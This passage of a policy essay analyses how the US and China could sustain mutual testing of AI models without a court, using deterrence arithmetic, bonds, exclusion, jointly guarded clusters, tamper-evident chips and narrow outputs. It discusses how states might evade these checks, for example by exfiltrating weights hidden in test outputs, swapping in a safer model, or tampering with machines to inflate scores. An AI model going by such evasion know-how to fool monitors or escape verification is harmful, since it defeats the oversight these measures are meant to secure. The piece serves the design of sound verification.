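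A court might make matters worse. Some studies of individual contracts suggest that outside penalties can crowd out the parties' own willingness to cooperate, and Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, think the same could happen between states. For instance, an institute that feared a tribunal might report only the faults the law required it to report. But they also say the best mix of enforcement depends on the agreement. The United States and China may have little goodwill for a tribunal to weaken.

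Self-enforcing agreements work badly if everyone knows when they will end. In the last test, neither side risks losing future tests by cheating, so each expects the other to cheat. Cheating in the second-to-last test then carries no penalty either, because both sides already expect cheating in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier test. The two states would therefore do better to leave the number of tests open.

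### When are future tests worth more than the secret?

In the earlier test of whether misuse pays, L stood for everything a wrongdoer would lose if held liable, such as damages, lost business or prison. Between rival states, the value of future cooperation can take its place, together with a bond, which is something of value placed with a third party and forfeited on breach. Theft does not pay when:

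s × G < c + p × (v × d ÷ (1 − d) + H)

As before, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is the gain if it does, c is the cost of trying, and p is the chance of being caught and penalised. The new letters are v for the benefit the potential thief gets from each round of tests, d for the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one, and H for the bond.

If d is 0.9, a benefit in the next round counts for 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now, perhaps because relations might collapse before then. All later rounds together are worth v × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), which equals v × d ÷ (1 − d), or nine times v.

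Suppose a secret is worth 100 to the thief, in arbitrary units, and an attempt is certain to succeed but costs 20. Each round of tests is worth 2, and the chance of being caught is 0.5. The future rounds are worth 18, but the thief would lose them only half the time, so they count for 9. Adding the cost of the attempt brings the total deterrent to 29. The bond has to make up the other 71, and because the thief would also lose it only half the time, it must exceed 142.

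| Change to the example | Value of future rounds | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | More than 142 |
| The chance of being caught falls to 0.1 | 18 | More than 782 |
| Each round is worth 10 instead of 2 | 90 | More than 70 |
| d falls to 0.5 because relations are poor | 2 | More than 158 |
| d rises to 0.99 because both expect the tests to last | 198 | None |
| Each session exposes a secret worth only 10 | 18 | None |

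This condition has to hold for each state, using that state's own figures. The state that is behind in AI may gain more from a theft, but it may also value the tests more because it learns from them what the leading state can do.

The last row looks like the easiest solution, since a state usually has more control over what it exposes than over how its rival sees the future. But small thefts can add up. A thief that has spent 20 on a way into the chip may be able to use it again in every session. Suppose it takes 10 each time until it is caught, and then loses all future rounds. With a 5 per cent chance of being caught in each session, its expected gain is about 69 in present value, at a cost of about 26. Repeated theft is worthwhile in this example whenever the chance of being caught is below about 22 per cent a session.

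Splitting one set of weights across ten sessions would achieve little if a thief could reassemble them. Small sessions work better when each exposes something separate, such as a new set of questions that nobody will use again.

### What makes a good bond?

Economists often call a bond of this kind a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguishes commitments, which parties exchange to support a deal, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Both mainly involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. A jointly funded testing centre could be such an investment if the building were useless for anything else, because each state would lose its share by ending the tests.

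A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but worth little to the party that holds it. Parisi (2017) illustrates this with Williamson's story of a besieged king who must give up one of his two daughters and sends the uglier one, because the enemy will be less tempted to keep her.

Under reciprocal exposure, each state would put its own model within the other's reach as a hostage, so that either could answer a theft with a theft. Model weights are poorly suited to this because each state might prefer having both models to having only its own, and the state with the weaker model would gain more from an exchange of thefts. Reciprocal exposure also fails if the victim doesn't notice the first theft, because it won't know to retaliate.

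Money has a similar problem, since the holder values it as much as the giver does. If the accuser received forfeited deposits, it would have a reason to invent breaches. A neutral bank could hold the deposit, as one did for the American claims against Iran, and pay any forfeited money to a third party.

The holder of a hostage can also misjudge how much the giver cares. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells the story of John Marshal, a 12th-century English baron whose young son was a hostage of King Stephen. John broke his word and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat. If a bank held a deposit under fixed rules instead, mercy would not prevent the penalty, but a government might still decide that a military advantage was worth more than the money.

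Mistakes could make a large bond unacceptable even to an honest state. Suppose an honest state had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly losing its bond in each session. Theft would then raise the chance of losing it by only 40 percentage points, so the bond in the example would have to exceed 182. An honest state would expect to lose about 18 a session through mistakes, in return for a benefit of 2, and would refuse to join. The chance of a mistake would have to be under about 1.4 per cent for the benefit to exceed the expected losses. When theft is hard to detect, the states would most need a large bond but would also be most likely to blame the wrong party.

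### Can other states add to the penalty?

If the United States alone stops testing with China, China loses only one partner. A wider group could impose a larger penalty by excluding a state that cheats from something it values. Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that international law often works this way. A commentator quoted in a summary of their argument on the international law blog Opinio Juris (*Outcasting*, 2011) notes that the World Trade Organization has "no jailhouse, no bail bondsmen, no blue helmets". The organization instead relies on members withholding trade benefits from those that break its rules.

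Members can punish a violation without retaliating in kind. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, limits trade in certain chemicals to its members, and a country that breaks the rules can lose those trading rights. Members of an AI testing agreement could similarly suspend a thief's access to shared safety research instead of leaking its secrets. If the thief lost 10 a round by being excluded from a larger group, instead of 2, the bond in the example would fall from 142 to 70.

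Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion has limits. It depends on detecting violations, and it works only if the target receives benefits that others can withdraw, so it had little effect on Burma, which was already isolated. It also favours powerful states. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling and received permission to suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations. By 2011 it had not done so, probably in part because the United States supplied more than half of its imports.

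These limits matter a great deal for AI. The United States and China have the most to offer a group of states that test AI models, so the other members would lose the most by excluding either one. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold.

### A substitute for each job the law does

In a commercial clean room, the law does more than impose penalties, and rival states would need substitutes for its other functions too.

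| In a commercial clean room | Possible substitute between rival states | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded premises, backed by criminal law | Joint custody, with seals and cameras that reveal tampering | A broken seal doesn't show who broke it or what they copied |
| Trust in the chip maker | Chips that both sides can inspect | A thorough inspection is slow and may destroy the chip |
| A clause limiting how the recipient may use data | Narrow outputs, agreed beforehand | The evaluator learns less |
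| An audit right | Inspectors who live on site | They can see only the site, and may be spies |
| Damages | A bond, reciprocal exposure or exclusion | The penalty may be too small for a very valuable secret |
| A judge | An agreed fact-finder | It can't search a foreign laboratory |

Several recent studies of AI treaties describe how states might build some of these substitutes. They are mostly about how one state could check that another is obeying limits on AI development, but much of the equipment would be the same.

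#### Two guards for one machine

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters that both sides help secure. If a Chinese institute tested an American model in one, China would supply, guard and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The United States would control the room around them so that it could stop the model's weights from leaving.

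American guards would check everything that went out, search the Chinese operators for storage devices, and watch what appeared on their screens. They might also need to line the room with metal to block radio signals. Someone could still steal data by bribing a guard, but the United States already accepts that risk wherever it stores secrets.

#### Chips that neither side has to take on trust

A chip made in one country may contain a back door, a hidden way in for its maker. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs, so a back door in one would achieve nothing by itself. Each bloc could also build a protective case, and one case would go inside the other.

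In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first report in the same series, such a case would respond to tampering by wiping the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its reports. It could also disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The owner could encrypt the model's weights so that only particular devices could use them. Aarne and Petrie's team sees the device as a substitute for a trusted third party, because rival powers are unlikely to agree on a person or an organisation to fill that role.

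The states would still have to check that the factory built what they designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest posting staff from each bloc at the factories and testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one.

That protects fairly well against large-scale cheating on a treaty but very poorly against the theft of a single set of weights. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and the chance of sampling that device would be 0.1 per cent. But a testing room needs few chips, so the two states could check a much larger share of them. If they bought 20 and took apart ten at random, they would have a 50 per cent chance of picking a single compromised chip.

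Chips already on sale are a much weaker starting point. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. They warn that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A treaty covering all large data centres might require spending on that scale, but an agreement to test a few models would not.

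#### Saying less, and watching more closely

A clause limiting the use of the answers is hard to enforce against a state, so the two sides could agree to release very little, perhaps just a pass or a fail. Even a full set of written answers is tiny compared with a model. If the weights fill one terabyte and each test may output at most ten megabytes, a thief who hid parts of the weights in the output would need about 100,000 tests to get them all out.

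A fixed list of questions makes the test less useful. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a good evaluation may require retraining the model or examining its internal workings, which such a list can't do. They suggest that the two states might jointly build an AI evaluator, let it investigate freely inside the secure room, and allow only its conclusions out. But both states would then have to trust the evaluator to be competent and hard to corrupt.

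Scher and Thiergart also consider inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. This would slow leaks but couldn't stop an inspector from remembering something useful and reporting it after going home. They add that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they are shown is the code that runs.

The fact-finder's job should be as narrow as possible. A panel with a member from each state and a neutral chair could decide whether a seal was intact or whether a chip matched its design, because both states would have access to the evidence.

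### What the treaty studies assume

These researchers plan for much stronger attackers than chip makers do. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks and have physical access to the chips. AMD and Intel exclude this kind of attack from what their enclaves protect against. Scher and Thiergart want safeguards that make cheating many times more expensive, for instance by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against states determined to hide violations.

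Scher and Thiergart also assume a good deal of cooperation, with political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. This makes them fairly optimistic, because governments that badly want an agreement can let inspectors into data centres while better technology is still years away. A modest exchange of model tests would need less political will than a treaty limiting AI development, but governments might also be less willing to pursue it.

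None of the three studies works out in detail how to punish a violation. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out. Baker and colleagues list some options, including sanctions, export controls, and cyber or military attacks, and hope that threatening these measures would make using them unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation can deter any detectable attack, and use a simple model to examine whether an agreement between two blocs would last.

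In their model, a bloc that breaks the agreement restarts an AI race, which it might win but which might also end in a catastrophe for both sides. The agreement holds when:

U × (1 − r) × w < 1

Here U is the value of winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. The chance of catastrophe is r, and w is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a bloc gains by cheating only if w is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, a w of 56 per cent is enough.

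Like the extended deterrence test, this one compares the gain from cheating with the value of carrying on. The main difference is that the danger of a race works as a penalty that nobody has to impose. A state that believes mutual testing makes a catastrophe less likely should put a higher value on each round, which raises v in the deterrence test.

The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather be conquered than destroyed, and that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting. They also rely on quick detection to keep a cheat from gaining a large lead. That is reasonable for a secret training programme that takes months, but a thief who steals finished weights gains the full advantage immediately.

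The technical methods may also miss the use of stolen weights. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, but a thief could run a stolen model on far fewer. They think two of their six methods, security features in the chips and devices that record data passing between chips, might also cover smaller uses. Both need considerable development before states could rely on them.

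### What if one theft is enough?

Model weights are the hardest secret to protect this way, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the owner can never get them back. If the secret in the example were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the bond would have to exceed 1,942. Theft might also weaken the threat to stop cooperating, because a state that had stolen its rival's best model would have much less need to keep testing it.

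The best reply is to keep the model's weights in the owner's country. In the test of Google's model, the weights never left Google's cloud. Two states could each test the other's model in the same way, inside its owner's country. The evaluator would then risk its questions, which it can replace for a fraction of what the model cost. If stealing the questions were worth 10 to the model's owner, the example would need no bond.

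An owner that keeps the weights in a building it controls might tamper with the machine to get a better score, or substitute a safer model for the one it really uses. Scher and Thiergart describe a check for substitution in which an enclave computes a fingerprint of the weights during the test and the evaluator compares it with the fingerprint of the model in public use. They consider this nearly solved in theory, though current chips may not be secure enough to rely on. The evaluator could also ask the public model some of the same questions and see whether it behaves the same way.

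Neither check would help with a model that the owner uses only in secret. To learn about such a model, the evaluator would need evidence from people inside the project or from its own spies. Joint custody would still be useful inside the owner's building, because an American-controlled room around Chinese-operated computers keeps the weights from leaving and makes the score harder to fake.

If the rules let the evaluator see some of the model's answers, it could still use them to train its own model. Limiting the number of answers would reduce this risk. Testing an older model would also reduce it, but the evaluator would then learn less about the newest models.

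### What if nobody can prove who did it?

Even if a copy of the weights turned up in China, Beijing could say it came from the developer's computers or that a third country had planted it. The developer could mark the copy used in the test with small changes that don't affect how it behaves, much as UK Biobank gives each project its own codes. But this conflicts with the check for substitution, because the marked copy wouldn't have the same fingerprint as the model in public use. A mark would also be useless if the thief never let anyone see the stolen copy.

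The two states could avoid some arguments by making whoever has custody responsible for a broken seal, regardless of who broke it. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for companies that break an international agreement. A government can usually detect a violation on its own territory sooner than foreign inspectors can, so if it fails to report one, the others could treat its silence as a sign that it was involved. Applying such rules is easier than searching for the culprit, but it would sometimes punish an honest government. A third country could also break a seal to try to end the cooperation.

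A state that wants to cancel the tests can act on an intelligence report it would never show a judge. Of the methods Baker and colleagues list, whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage are the most likely to reveal that a military laboratory had read the answers. Rival states already spy on each other, so there is probably some chance of being caught even without inspections. But each state would have to guess how much the other's spies could see, and a government that thought its laboratory was secure would have little fear of being caught.

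### What if retaliation gets out of hand?

With no judge to settle a dispute, each state might keep retaliating, believing it was right. More severe penalties would make a mistaken accusation more harmful, and those listed by Baker and colleagues range up to military force.

The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on the responses in advance. For unclear evidence, Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to the computers involved, and finally partial penalties. Most modern systems of exclusion require a ruling first, and Hathaway and Shapiro think this kind of delay is one reason. The delay gives tempers time to cool and keeps the penalty from destroying the cooperation it is meant to protect.

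A broken seal could also trigger an automatic pause, so neither government would have to accuse the other of theft. But a mild response deters less. In the example, a thief who expects to miss only the next round risks losing 1.8, compared with 18 if the tests end for good.

Ending the tests at the first alarm would be no better. With a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, the value of the future rounds would fall from 18 to about 8.5, even for an honest state, because the tests would be much less likely to last. A thief would lose about 7.4 from a five-round pause, and the tests could still resume if the seal had broken by accident. Aarne and Petrie add that a state caught cheating could help to rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections, although its rival would also wonder what else it had hidden.
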